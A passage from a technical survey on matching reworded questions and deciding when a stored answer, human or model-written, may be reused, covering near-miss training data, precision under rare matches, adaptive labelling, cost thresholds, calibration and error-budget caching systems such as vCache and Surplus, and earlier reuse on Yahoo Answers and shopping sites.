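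Even correctly labelled near misses can do harm. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) examines MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark for finding competition mathematics problems that appear in different words. A language model wrote the correct match and three near misses for each problem. On the hardest level, the correct match is a thorough rewording, while each near miss is the original problem with one small change that alters the task. An embedding model that relies on surface wording ranks the near misses first, so nearly every model scores close to zero.

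The researchers took one small embedding model and trained copies of it on the same reworded problems, varying only the near misses. They then tested each copy on the benchmark and on real repeats, which were olympiad problems printed in different languages in different countries' booklets. The figures are the percentage of searches in which a correct match came first:

| Training | Benchmark, hardest level | Real repeats |
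|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 84.7 |
| Rewordings only | 0.0 | 93.8 |
| With near misses checked by computer algebra | 10.3 | 78.0 |
| With near misses from an unrelated prompt | 17.0 | 85.5 |
| With near misses from the benchmark's own prompt | 20.7 | 83.9 |

Every set of near misses raised the benchmark score but lowered the score on real repeats. Rewordings alone gave the best result on real repeats but none on the benchmark, so a developer who chose a model by its benchmark score would have rejected the most useful model.

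The set of real repeats contains no near misses, so it can't test whether a matcher rejects them. The training was also entirely in English, which may have caused some of the loss by weakening the model's grasp of how languages correspond. To test rejection, Habibullah and colleagues built near misses using computer algebra and no language model. On these, the models with the highest scores on the benchmark's hardest level did worse than the one trained on algebra-checked near misses, because they had partly learned to recognise the way one prompt altered problems.

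This is consistent with the PAWS result, where training on near misses did not hurt performance on ordinary Quora pairs. BERT read both questions together, while these models had to fit everything about a problem into one embedding. A model that reads both questions together may more easily learn a small distinction without disturbing its other judgments, though neither study tests this explanation. A cautious design would protect the search's recall by using near misses mainly to train the second-stage scorer. Either way, the test set should include repeat questions that real askers wrote.

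### Why rare matches lower precision

In Quora's data, more than one pair in three is a duplicate. In a real store, almost none are. Ten thousand questions form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. Suppose 5,000 of these are equivalent and a scorer finds 90% of them, while wrongly accepting only 1% of the rest:

correct matches = 0.90 × 5,000 = 4,500

false matches = 0.01 × 49,990,000 = 499,900

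precision = 4,500 / (4,500 + 499,900) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of declared matches would be wrong. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the scorer could accept only 500 of the non-matching pairs, or about one in 100,000.

In general, if a share p of the pairs is equivalent, r is the recall and f is the share of non-equivalent pairs that the scorer accepts, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

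A cache that checks only the nearest stored questions avoids nearly all the unrelated pairs, but most of the pairs it checks may still not match. Suppose 1,000 new questions arrive and 100 of them have an equivalent in the store. The cache correctly reuses an answer for 90 of those 100 and wrongly reuses one for 45 (5%) of the other 900. A third of the 135 reused answers are wrong. An error budget limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, which here is 4.5%.

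Published test scores can be converted in the same way. *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* (2025) reports a precision of 84% and a recall of 88% on Quora pairs, in a test where about half the pairs were duplicates. The system wrongly accepted 17% of the non-duplicates. At the same rates, it would make 88 correct matches and 153 false ones on the 1,000 questions, and its precision would fall to 37%. This conversion is rough because the nearest stored questions might be easier or harder to tell apart than Quora's non-duplicates, but precision would certainly fall.

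A long shortlist also makes a wrong match more likely. If a scorer wrongly accepts 1% of non-equivalent candidates and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Real errors aren't independent, but a cache that returns the highest-scoring candidate will tend to pick one whose score is far too high.

Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, measured something close to this. They filled a cache with the questions and other sentences from a test set of 74,265 pairs, retrieved 50 candidates for each query and let a pair scorer choose the best. Their measure is the average precision of the cache as it goes from answering almost no queries to answering all of them. Even a perfect scorer can't reach 1, because a cache that answers every query must give wrong answers to those without a match.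 If a share p of queries has a match, precision stays at 1 until the cache has answered that share, and after that it is p/c when the cache answers a share c. The highest possible score is therefore

p + ∫ₚ¹ (p/c) dc = p(1 − ln p)

This score is 0.81 in the test, where 45% of queries had a match, and would be 0.33 if only 10% did. Scores from datasets with different shares of matches are therefore not comparable.

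The best embedding model scored 0.445 on its own, and none of the ten second-stage scorers improved on it. Two scorers trained to label each pair "same" or "different" did worst, with 0.290 and 0.171, although they had separated the labelled pairs fairly well in an ordinary test. The one that scored 0.171 was trained on 40 million pairs, 38 times as many as the other. The extra pairs didn't help that scorer, which had never learned to compare one candidate with another. Baral and colleagues report that training on the relative order of candidates, or rescaling each score against the other candidates, reduces the drop in score.

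Baral and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that a second stage always helps, but the measured error rates may be too high. They count a match as correct only if the cache returns the other sentence in the labelled pair, so returning a different sentence with the same meaning counts as a mistake. The scorers were also small (the ones the team trained had about 150 million parameters), so a large language model might do better.

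### Choosing which pairs to label

Mussmann and colleagues tested how well scorers identify duplicates when duplicates are as rare as in a real collection. They paired every question in their Quora test set with every other, which gave 8.5 billion pairs, and about one pair in 190,000 was a duplicate. Because there were too many pairs to label by hand, they treated two questions as duplicates if a chain of Quora's duplicate labels connected them, and as different otherwise. They summarised each result by average precision, which is the precision averaged over all levels of recall.

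Four models that take both questions as input together were 80% to 84% accurate on the usual balanced pairs, but across all pairs the best had an average precision of 2.4%. Some errors involved unrelated questions, as when one model confidently matched "How do I overcome seasonal affective disorder?" with "How do I solve puberty problem?" Quora's non-duplicates are mostly on related topics, so the training data contained very few unrelated pairs. In a two-stage system, the search would remove many of these pairs before they reached the scorer, so 2.4% underestimates the precision of a cache.

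Labelling random pairs isn't a solution. Mussmann and colleagues simulated the labelling of 232,100 random pairs and found one duplicate. Their alternative, adaptive labelling, works in rounds:

1. Label the 2,048 pairs with the most similar embeddings.
2. Train an embedding model on all the labels so far.
3. Use the model to find the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each question, and pick the pairs whose probability of being duplicates is closest to one half.
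4. Label those pairs and train again, with each round half as large again as the last.

After ten rounds, this had used 232,100 labels, of which 87,594 were duplicates. The same embedding model, trained on different sets of pairs, gave these results:

| Pairs used for training | Average precision | Precision at 20% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Quora's own labelled pairs | 15.4% | 29.3% |
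| The most similar pairs, chosen once | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| The least certain pairs, chosen in rounds | 32.5% | 60.2% |

Adaptive labelling raised the embedding model's average precision from 15.4% to 32.5%. The average precision of a model that reads both questions together rose from 2.4% to 8.9% on the adaptively chosen pairs. The paper's summary compares 2.4% with 32.5%, but those figures come from different kinds of model.

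The true precision was probably higher, because Quora's labels are incomplete. When the researchers checked 50 apparent false matches between similar questions by hand, only 32% were real errors, and the rest were duplicates that Quora had not labelled. Correcting for this raised the estimated precision at 20% recall on their development data from 55% to 79%. The model still missed four in five duplicates, and about one in five of its matches was wrong.

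Adaptive labelling also needs far fewer labels. With 16,640 labels, it slightly outperformed a model trained on 232,100 pairs chosen once for their similarity. Raters in the PAWS project took about 24 seconds per judgement, so one person could label 16,640 pairs in 111 hours at that speed. A worker who takes 15 minutes per question would answer about 440 questions in that time, so the matcher would have to spare workers more than 440 answers to save time overall. Pairs that come with notes and sub-answers would take longer to judge.

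Mussmann and colleagues simulated their annotators from existing labels, so the labels they requested always matched the ones used in the test. Real annotators make mistakes, and they are most likely to do so on the least certain pairs. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) proposes using part of the budget to recheck suspicious labels. If an annotator is wrong one time in ten and the mistakes are independent, the risk of a lasting error almost disappears by the third check. However, repeated checks won't settle the self-help books example if every annotator has the same loose idea of a duplicate.

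Once a store is running, the matches its own program makes are a more relevant source of pairs. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* logged every answer its caches reused and sampled evenly across five bands of embedding distance, so that doubtful matches near the threshold were well represented. This gave 13,669 different pairs to judge. If each band is weighted by its share of all reused answers, a sample like this can show how often false matches occur in use, but it contains no missed matches. To find those, annotators would also have to judge pairs that the program rejected.

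## Deciding when a stored answer may be reused

A reuse rule determines from a pair scorer's number whether to return the stored answer or ask a worker. The right cut-off depends on how harmful a false match and a missed match would each be.

### Comparing the two costs

Let p be the probability that the stored answer serves the new question as well as a fresh one would, C the cost of asking a worker, and L the loss from a wrong answer. Reuse pays if

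(1 − p) × L < C

or, rearranged, if p > 1 − C/L. If a fresh answer costs 10 dollars and a wrong one does 500 dollars of damage, p has to exceed 1 − 10/500, or 98%. At 95%, each reuse would save 10 dollars and lose 25 on average. If a wrong answer did only 20 dollars of damage, anything better than an even chance would be enough.

The cut-off should therefore vary with the question. In the 40-worker tree described earlier, a stored answer just below the root replaces 13 workers and saves 130 dollars. With the same loss of 500 dollars, the cut-off there would be 74%. But the loss would probably also be larger, because such an answer feeds directly into the final one.

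The formula assumes that fresh answers are always right. If workers get a share e of questions wrong, a false match does extra damage only when the fresh answer would have been right, so L shrinks to (1 − e)L. With e at 10%, the cut-off falls only slightly, from 98% to 97.8%.

*Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (Liu, Atalar and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison for language models. Its rule is to run the model if that costs no more than the expected loss from a mismatch, and otherwise to reuse the closest stored answer. It measures that loss by the distance between embeddings. This makes the problem easier to analyse, but distance is a poor measure of the harm a mismatch does. Swapping two digits in a multiplication, for example, may hardly change its embedding but could ruin a calculation.

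Checking for a match also adds a cost to every question, including those with no match. *MemBoost* (Köster, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that either answers from stored material or passes the question to a larger model. This saves money only if the avoided calls to the larger model would have cost more than all the searching and checking. The condition is easy to meet when the alternative is asking a person, because human answers are expensive. If a check costs 5 cents and a person's answer costs 10 dollars, checking breaks even when it saves one answer in every 200 questions, before counting the cost of errors.

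### Calibration, and asking as the default

The cost rule needs a probability, but most scores aren't probabilities. A cosine of 0.98 doesn't mean a 98% chance that the stored answer is right. A scorer is calibrated if its scores agree with the observed frequencies, so that about 98 of every 100 pairs scored 0.98 are true matches. Developers can test this by grouping labelled pairs with similar scores and counting the matches in each group.

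Confirming a high cut-off takes many labelled pairs. If only 98% of the matches in a group were right, the chance of drawing 149 in a row without an error would be just under 5%. A developer who wants to be reasonably sure that more than 98% of the matches are right therefore needs about 149 labelled pairs with no errors, and more if any are wrong.

Calibration can also fail when a scorer is used on a new store. Of Quora's pairs, 37% were duplicates. If only 10% of the candidates in a new store are true matches, and nothing else about the pairs has changed, the odds of a match at any given score fall by a factor of about five. A score of 0.98 would then correspond to odds of about 9 to 1 instead of 49 to 1, or a 90% chance of a match. Under the 10-dollar and 500-dollar costs, a program that relied on the original score would lose money on such matches.

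Because of these uncertainties, a program should reuse a stored answer only when it has positive evidence that the two questions match. Otherwise it should ask a worker, including when the score is doubtful, the context is incomplete or the question is unlike anything in its labelled data. Machine-learning researchers use the term "selective prediction" for systems that abstain when they are unsure. Abstaining is often awkward because somebody still has to make the decision, but in a question tree, the worker who would have answered anyway can make it.

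### One threshold for every question

GPTCache, an open-source cache released in 2023, uses the simplest rule, a fixed threshold for the similarity of two embeddings.

This rule gives no assurance about errors, because the threshold applies to similarity and not to correctness. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested it and several other rules on five streams of questions for language models:

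- LmArena contains chat prompts, along with rewordings that a language model wrote.
- Classification contains requests to sort texts into categories.
- SearchQueries contains web searches.
- ClassificationSorted contains classification requests arranged by category, so that the subject changes as the stream goes on.
- Combo mixes several datasets in a fixed order.

With a threshold of 0.97, GPTCache reused answers for 66% of LmArena questions and 23% of SearchQueries questions. This threshold was far too lenient for both streams, because more than 2% of all questions in each received a wrong answer in at least one run. It was probably too strict for Combo, where GPTCache reused answers for only 0.3% of questions.

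Tuning the similarity threshold on a sample did not reliably keep errors within a set limit. Cui and colleagues set aside a fifth of each shuffled stream, picked the threshold that allowed the most reuse within the limit, and applied it to the rest. In each of the nine settings they tried, at least one run exceeded the limit. One likely reason is that the store was larger in the main test than in the sample. As a store grows, a new question is more likely to resemble a stored question with a different meaning, so the same similarity score may be weaker evidence of a match.

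### Setting an error budget

The alternative is to fix the acceptable number of errors and let the program find the threshold. For T questions, the error budget is

(1/T) Σ hₜ (1 − cₜ) ≤ δ

Here hₜ is 1 if the cache reuses an answer for question t and 0 if it doesn't, and cₜ is 1 if the stored answer is right for that question and 0 if it is wrong. Each wrong reuse adds 1 to the sum. With 1,000 questions and a budget of 1%, the cache may make at most 10 errors.

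The sum is divided by the total number of questions, not the number of reused answers, so a cache that gets 10 reused answers wrong stays within the budget whether it reuses 500 answers or only 20.

Conformal risk control, a general statistical method, can turn a budget into a threshold. The cache asks the model every question in an early part of the stream, compares each new answer with the closest stored one, and counts how many errors each possible threshold would have caused. After n such questions, it picks the loosest threshold for which

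(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ

The added 1 allows for an error on the next question. With 999 labelled questions and a budget of 1%, the threshold may cause at most 9 errors on the sample. At that budget, any threshold that allows reuse needs at least 99 labelled questions to qualify, even if it causes no errors.

In return, the expected error rate on the next question is at most δ, provided that the question is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. A cache doesn't quite meet this condition even on a shuffled stream, because its store keeps growing. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, a conformal threshold set on the first 10% of each stream still kept errors within the limit on all three shuffled streams and on Combo. On ClassificationSorted, with an error limit of 1%, it gave wrong answers to 11% to 13% of all questions. The threshold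 suited the early categories, and the method didn't revise it when later ones arrived.

### A curve for each stored question

vCache, which Luis Gaspar Schroeder and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the single threshold with a curve for every stored question. The reason is that some questions tolerate rewording better than others. A question about the height of Mont Blanc has many near-identical neighbours about other mountains, so it may need a stricter cut-off than a question about an unusual subject.

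The curve is a logistic function of the similarity s between the new question and the stored one:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t)))

The number t is the similarity at which the stored answer has a 50% chance of being right, and γ sets how steeply that chance rises around t. With t = 0.90 and γ = 100, the chance is 88% at a similarity of 0.92 and 99.3% at 0.95.

vCache learns the two numbers from labels. Whenever it runs the model on a new question, it finds the closest stored question, compares the two answers, and records the similarity along with whether the answers agreed. A few labels could fit many curves, so vCache doesn't trust the best fit. It computes a pessimistic estimate, α, from the range of curves that the labels leave plausible, and reuses the stored answer with probability

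δ / (1 − α), or 1 if that is smaller

If α is a true lower limit on the chance that the stored answer is right, the chance that it is wrong is at most 1 − α. Multiplying this by the chance of reuse gives at most δ, so each question has at most a δ chance of receiving a wrong reused answer. When δ is 1% and α is 95%, the cache reuses the answer one time in five. When α is 99% or higher, it always reuses the answer.

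This guarantee is stronger than a budget for the whole stream because it covers each question. But it holds only if the logistic curve has the right shape and the questions are independent draws from a stable source. It also conflicts with the cost rule. With our example costs, reusing an answer that has a 5% chance of being wrong loses money on average, and reusing it only one time in five reduces the loss but doesn't make reuse worthwhile.

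The promise also covers only agreement with the model, whose answers may be wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) describes a re-implementation of vCache in which 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong. The model's own accuracy was only 8% to 38%, so the cache was mostly repeating the model's errors. Without the allowance for uncertain curves, the cache reused answers for about 85% of questions, but accuracy fell below that of the model answering every question afresh. The test used a smaller embedding model than the original paper, so the exact figures may not apply to the original system.

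vCache is cautious in practice. Cui and colleagues report that it never reuses an answer until the stored question has at least four labels of its own. With a budget of 1%, between 33% and 64% of its decisions on the three shuffled streams involved a question with fewer. Across the budgets tested on those streams, it used only 12% to 55% of the errors it was allowed. The multi-embedding cache of Noshad and colleagues keeps the same rule and changes only the measure of similarity.

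### Checking a match after answering

Apple's Krites system adds the language-model judge described earlier to a fixed threshold. Singh and colleagues designed it for a store of answers that people or larger models have vetted in advance. If a new question is close to a vetted one but below the threshold, the user gets an ordinary answer without delay, and the judge evaluates the pair in the background. If the judge approves the match, the system stores the vetted answer under the new wording so that it can retrieve it for later questions.

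In simulations with a perfect judge, this raised the share of questions that received a vetted answer from 8.2% to 19.4% on chat prompts and from 2.2% to 8.6% on web searches. The total amount of reuse stayed the same, so the change improved the quality of the reused answers but saved no additional model calls.

Krites has no error budget. Singh and colleagues argue that if the judge wrongly approves a share ε of the pairs it examines, and a share P of all questions later receive an answer it approved, the judge adds errors to at most ε × P of all questions. That limit can be too low. If the judge examines 100 pairs, approves 10 and is wrong about one of those, then ε is 1%, but a tenth of the approved answers are wrong. If people use all ten equally often, the added errors come to 0.10 × P, not 0.01 × P. The limit holds only if ε is the share of errors among approved answers, weighted by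 how often each one is used.

The benefit of a judgement also depends on how often the same wording is asked again. If the judge approves one pair in five, and each approved wording turns up twice more, each judgement leads to 0.4 reuses on average. A question tree could instead run the judge before sending the question to a worker, since the check takes far less time than a worker's answer. If the judge approved the pair, the new asker could use the stored answer straight away, so the judgement would be useful even if nobody asked the question again.

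### One budget for the whole stream

Surplus, the system that Cui and colleagues propose, treats the error budget as a single sum to spend across the stream. It spends that sum on the questions with the lowest risk:

1. Find the closest stored question and estimate the risk that its answer is wrong. The estimate uses labels from that question and from its known rewordings. If these are too few, it uses an average over groups with a similar record.
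2. Put the new question in one of 48 bins, ordered from lowest risk to highest.
3. If the bin is closed, run the model.
4. If the bin is open, reuse the stored answer with a probability of 80%. Otherwise audit it by running the model anyway.
5. Whenever the model runs, compare its answer with the stored one and add the result to the bin's record.
6. After every 100 questions, recalculate which bins to open.

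For the last step, let φ be the audit rate, N the number of questions in a bin and w the estimated share of them for which the stored answer is wrong. Opening a set of bins should give an error rate of

(1 − φ) × (sum of N × w over the open bins) / T

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 questions fall evenly into three bins, with risks of 0.5%, 2% and 8%. With an audit rate of 20%, opening the first two bins gives an error rate of 0.8 × (0.5 + 2)/1,000, or 0.2%. Opening all three gives 0.84%. Surplus aims for three quarters of the budget, so with a 1% budget it would leave the riskiest bin closed. It also adds a margin for uncertainty in each estimate, opens at most three more bins at a time, and can close any number at once.

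Pooling lets the cache reuse answers from a bin with a 2% risk every time they aren't audited, as long as safer reuses keep the total risk down. Someone whose question falls in that bin has less protection than under vCache.

Surplus also keeps a running estimate of the errors it has already made. The estimate comes from the audits, because reusing an old answer doesn't reveal the right one. If φ is the audit rate, each wrong answer found in an audit counts as (1 − φ)/φ errors among the answers that went out, which is 4 errors at an audit rate of 20%.

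This estimate is unbiased because each wrong stored answer in an open bin raises the estimate and the true number of errors by the same expected amount. With probability φ, an audit catches the wrong answer and adds (1 − φ)/φ to the estimate, so the estimate rises by φ × (1 − φ)/φ = 1 − φ on average. With probability 1 − φ, the answer goes to the user and adds 1 to the true number of errors, which therefore also rises by 1 − φ on average. Summed over the stream, the expected estimate equals the expected number of errors.

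The argument requires only that answers are chosen for audit at random, independently of whether they are wrong. It holds even if the risk scores are poor or the stream has changed, so audits can reveal a problem that the risk model does not detect.

Unbiased estimates can still be inaccurate. At an audit rate of 20%, the estimate typically differs from the true number of errors by about twice the square root of the number of wrong answers that came up. If 100 came up, about 80 reach users and the estimate is typically off by about 20. If only five came up, there is a 33% chance that the audits catch none of them.

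Surplus compares the audit estimate with a second one based on the bins' records and uses whichever is larger. If errors are accumulating faster than the budget allows, it closes bins.

### How the rules compared

Cui and colleagues tested each rule with budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on all five streams, which makes 15 settings. Each stream contained between 27,500 and 120,000 questions. A rule counted as within budget only if no run exceeded the budget. The figures for each stream are the percentages of questions that received a stored answer under the three budgets, in that order. GPTCache has one figure per stream because its threshold, here 0.99, does not depend on the budget.

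| | GPTCache | Conformal | vCache | Krites | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LmArena | 32.3 | 1.7 / 3.6 / 9.4 | 8.4 / 16.4 / 30.5 | 13.5 / 13.5 / 37.8 | 22.1 / 25.5 / 32.4 |
| Classification | 14.8 | 8.1 / 19.2 / 26.4 | 9.8 / 17.4 / 33.7 | 23.4 / 35.9 / 35.9 | 17.5 / 25.5 / 33.9 |
| SearchQueries | 8.6 | 2.3 / 5.4 / 10.9 | 1.9 / 3.5 / 6.6 | 13.1 / 18.7 / 25.6 | 3.8 / 6.9 / 11.9 |
| ClassificationSorted | 14.9 | 49.3 / 61.8 / 72.8 | 19.6 / 38.9 / 79.5 | 14.2 / 14.2 / 15.0 | 25.7 / 36.4 / 47.7 |
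| Combo | 0.1 | 0.4 / 1.0 / 2.0 | 4.0 / 7.6 / 15.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 5.2 / 9.5 / 17.2 |
| Settings within budget | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Worst error rate, as a multiple of the budget | 5.2 | 18.0 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.84 |

Surplus was the only rule that stayed within budget everywhere. On the three shuffled streams, it reused 40% more answers than vCache. Some of the highest figures in the table come from rules that exceeded the budget, including vCache's 79.5% and all three figures for the conformal threshold on ClassificationSorted.

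Changing streams caused the worst failures. When Cui and colleagues removed both the labels from closed bins and the ledger, Surplus's error rate on ClassificationSorted reached 1.2 times the budget. Removing only one of them did not cause this failure. When they kept Surplus's shared risk estimates but returned to vCache's rule for each question, errors on the changing streams reached 2.8 times the budget. Sharing labels between questions therefore seems dangerous without a check on total errors.

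Part of Surplus's lead comes from comparing the rules at the same stated budget. On LmArena, vCache with a 2% budget reused more answers than Surplus with a 1% budget and gave fewer wrong ones (0.26% of all questions, compared with 0.52%). An operator who knew that vCache would be this cautious could have given it a looser budget. On SearchQueries, however, Surplus with a 1% budget reused more answers and made fewer errors than vCache with a 2% budget.

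The system's designers ran these tests themselves, although they fixed its settings on separate data and checked their version of vCache against the official code. The results also depend on what counts as a correct answer. For Classification, two questions match if a language model gave them the same answer. For the other two shuffled streams, the labels come from groups of equivalent questions that language models helped to build. The SearchQueries groups join questions through chains of judged matches, so small differences can add up. Human reviewers from the team applied a stricter standard to search matches than the one used for these labels, so the true error rate there was probably higher than reported.

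A stricter standard of correctness can also sharply reduce reuse. When Cui and colleagues had a newer language model judge the answers on one ordering of LmArena, Surplus with a 1% budget reused 4.8% of answers and vCache reused 3.0%. With the benchmark's labels, their average reuse rates on that stream were 25.5% and 16.4%.

### Staying within budget and still losing money

In the published results on SearchQueries with a 1% budget, Surplus reused answers for 6.9% of questions and gave wrong answers to 0.66%. About one in ten reused answers was wrong, so Surplus fell far short of the 98% certainty that the cost rule requires at our example costs. For every 1,000 questions, the cache would save about 690 dollars in human answers and do about 3,300 dollars of damage. vCache would also lose money, saving 350 dollars and doing about 2,060 dollars of damage.

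On LmArena, vCache with a 1% budget would save about 1,640 dollars per 1,000 questions and lose 610. Surplus would save 2,550 and lose 2,600, so the system with more reuse would be the worse choice. These results depend on the assumed costs, but they illustrate why an error budget shouldn't be the only limit. When safe reuses leave part of a pooled budget unused, the system can use the remainder for risky reuses that aren't worth making. A designer could prevent this by keeping a bin closed whenever its risk is above C/L (2% in the example), however much of the budget remains.

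### What a label costs when people answer

Cui and colleagues describe the labels from ordinary model calls as free, because the model would have run anyway. In one sense, labels from people are free too. When a program declines to reuse an answer, a worker supplies the new one that somebody needed, and the program can compare it with the stored answer. But reuse would have saved the cost of the new answer, which is 10 dollars here.

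vCache's four labels are therefore expensive. Consider a question that comes up several times in different words. The first worker answers it, and four more have to answer rewordings before the program can reuse anything. The table gives the number of human answers that a perfect matcher would save and the most that a rule requiring four labels could save.

| Times the question comes up | Perfect matcher | Rule requiring four labels |
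|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 50 | 49 | 45 |

The actual savings would be smaller. Four labels make reuse possible but don't guarantee it, and the version of vCache in these tests also stores each reworded question as a new entry. Later rewordings may be closest to different entries, so each entry would get fewer labels.

In a hypothetical stream of 1,000 questions, 400 come up once, 100 come up twice, 40 come up five times and 20 come up ten times. A perfect matcher would save 100 + 160 + 180 = 440 answers, or 4,400 dollars. The rule requiring four labels could save at most 100 answers, all from the questions that come up ten times. Learning when to reuse answers would use up more than three quarters of the possible saving.

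Pooling can recover much of this, because the program learns about a type of match once, not separately for each question. In the tests, Surplus reused answers from stored questions that had no labels of their own. In the imagined stream, suppose workers answer the first 149 repeats afresh, the program finds no errors, and it then accepts similar matches. With an audit rate of 20%, it would reuse answers for about 233 of the remaining 291 repeats. That would save 2,330 dollars, just over half of what a perfect matcher would save. In a stream ten times as long with the same pattern, the 149 labels would be a much smaller part of the repeats, so the share would rise to 77%, while the rule requiring four labels would stay at 23%.

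The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that all the matches are about equally risky and that none of the labels reveals an error. Surplus also needs a long stream of questions, because it starts with almost all its bins closed and reconsiders them only every 100 questions. In Ought's tree of 195 assignments, it could have opened more bins only once, so a program that reuses human answers would have to collect labels across many trees. Questions within a tree also tend to arrive in clusters on the same subject, which resembles the sorted stream on which the conformal threshold failed.

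Auditing less often would save money but give the designer less information. If 10 of 1,000 possible reuses are wrong, auditing 20% of them requires about 200 answers, which cost about 2,000 dollars, and has an 11% chance of missing all 10 errors. Auditing 5% costs 500 dollars but has a 60% chance of missing them all. At either rate, audits are an unreliable way to detect errors in a small store.

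### When two workers disagree

Comparing two people's answers also counts ordinary disagreement between them. Suppose two workers who see the same wording give different answers 10% of the time. A program that treats every disagreement as an error would reach a 1% limit on errors across all questions by reusing answers for just 10% of them, even if every matched pair of questions meant the same thing.

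Designers could instead measure the extra disagreement that matching causes. If 2% of matches were false and always led to a different answer, disagreement would rise from 10% to about 12%. By the usual formula, distinguishing those two rates takes about 3,800 pairs of answers for reused questions and as many for identical ones. At 10 dollars for each new answer, that would cost over 70,000 dollars. Cui and colleagues found that Surplus stayed within budget on validation data when they reversed 5% or 10% of its labels at random. Human disagreement, however, is concentrated on questions that call for judgement, so a program might learn that good matches on those questions are risky.

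Having people judge the match directly is much cheaper. At the same rate of pay, and at the 24 seconds per judgement that raters took in the PAWS project, one judgement costs about 27 cents, so 149 would cost 40 dollars instead of 1,490. A person could also check doubtful matches before reuse, since a 27-cent check saves a dollar on average if the candidate has a one in ten chance of being right.

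Pair judgements are only as good as the instructions given to the judges, and they can miss differences that appear only in the answers, as when people respond differently to "forbid" and "not allow". It would be sensible to use pair judgements for most labels and for checking doubtful matches, and to reserve fresh answers for a small random sample. For that sample, someone should decide whether the stored answer would have served the new asker, not just whether it matches the fresh one.

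## What happened where people's answers were reused

TurKit and CrowdDB reused a paid answer only when the new request had the same key as the old one. A few other projects gave a person's answer to somebody who had asked in different words, and measured how well it worked. Most of these projects predate language models that could answer such questions well. They differ mainly in who decided that the old answer was good enough to reuse.

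### Old answers to unanswered questions on Yahoo

Yahoo Answers was a website where people answered one another's questions. About 15% of the English questions got no answer, although the site held a huge archive of resolved ones. Shtok and colleagues (2012), in *Learning from the Past*, found that around a quarter of questions in some categories recurred within a year. They counted repeated titles, but questions with the same title can describe quite different problems, so old answers may have suited a smaller share of questions.

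The program first looked for resolved questions whose cosine similarity to the new one was above 0.9. A classifier then used features of the new question, the old question and the old answer to estimate how likely the old answer was to satisfy the new asker. If the estimate was too low, the program gave no answer.

A threshold of 0.9 is strict for a measure based on shared words. If every word has the same weight, two ten-word titles with nine words in common score 0.9. "How tall is Mont Blanc?" and "What is the height of Mont Blanc?" would score far below that. The first stage therefore missed many true rewordings, but the pairs that passed were mostly about the same thing, so the classifier mainly had to determine whether the details fitted.

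Shtok and colleagues tested the classifier on archived questions and then ran three automatic accounts on the live site, in the beauty and style, health, and pets categories. They measured the accounts' accuracy, how many questions they could cover, and how satisfied the askers were. An asker knows better than a hired rater what the question was for, so satisfaction is good evidence that an answer was useful, but weaker evidence that it was true, particularly in the health category.

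Later work dealt with details that a similarity score tends to miss. *An Entity-Based approach to Answering Recurrent and Non-Recurrent Questions with Past Answers* (Andy, Rwebangira and Sekine, 2016) also compared the people, places and products named in each question. Search methods commonly add up the weights of the words that two texts share. *That's Not My Question* (Petersil, Mejer and colleagues, 2016) also gave weights to unmatched words, so an extra "pregnant" in a question about cold medicine could count heavily against an old answer.

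Even when two questions match perfectly, the stored answer may be bad because it is old. *Sustainable Questions* (2012) treats this as a separate problem and proposes measures for telling lasting answers from those that expire. Advice on removing a wine stain can stay good for decades, but an answer about the cheapest phone contract can't.

In a public competition in 2015, programs had to answer questions as people posted them to Yahoo Answers. Denis Savenkov of Emory University entered a system that collected answers to similar past questions along with passages from the web, ranked them all with one model and returned the top one. The model learned from questions and answers in the Yahoo archive, so it compared each candidate answer directly with the new question. Three of the researchers behind the 2012 study had meanwhile turned to a different remedy. *Will My Question Be Answered?* describes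 their method for predicting, before someone posts a question, how many answers it will get. Yahoo Answers closed in 2021.

### Borrowing answers from similar products

Online shops have the same problem on a larger scale, because customers ask the same few questions about thousands of products. Amazon Science's *Predicting answers to product questions using similar products* explains that automatic tools in such shops typically search an archive of resolved questions, but often find nothing relevant. For example, a new pair of jeans has no past questions of its own, but a customer has probably already reported whether other jeans shrink in the wash.

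*Answering Product-Questions by Utilizing Questions from Other Contextually Similar Products* (2021) describes a system that uses those answers. For each question, it retrieves the 500 nearest questions by embedding, then keeps only those to which a pair scorer gives more than 0.9. The pair scorer was much more accurate than simpler measures at recognising similar questions:

| Method | Accuracy |
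|---|---|
| Always giving the commoner label | 53.1% |
| Word overlap | 62.0% |
| Cosine of embeddings, two models | 69.6% and 70.7% |
| Pair scorer that reads both questions | 83.2% |

The matching questions are about different products, so even a good match may not have a reusable answer. The answer to "Will these jeans shrink?" may be yes for one pair and no for another. The system learns which products tend to get the same answers to the same questions, then predicts an answer by combining those for the most similar products. It did better than strong alternatives mainly when it had about ten or more similar answered questions. A question tree would seldom hold ten answers to nearly the same question, and a worker who needs a fact about one particular thing can't use an average of answers about other things.

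### Published answers to health questions

Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman's medical system used 47,457 question-answer pairs from trusted medical sources. For each new question, a search engine found candidate stored questions, and a classifier helped rank them by whether the new question entailed the stored one, in the one-way sense described earlier.

Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman also discuss a competition in which programs re-ranked questions from a forum for residents of Qatar. The organisers assumed that the answers to a similar question would also be correct for the new one, whereas the medical definition includes the answer in the test for a match. Even finding similar questions was hard. The best system in 2017 had a mean average precision of 47.22%, a measure that is high when true matches come near the top of each list.

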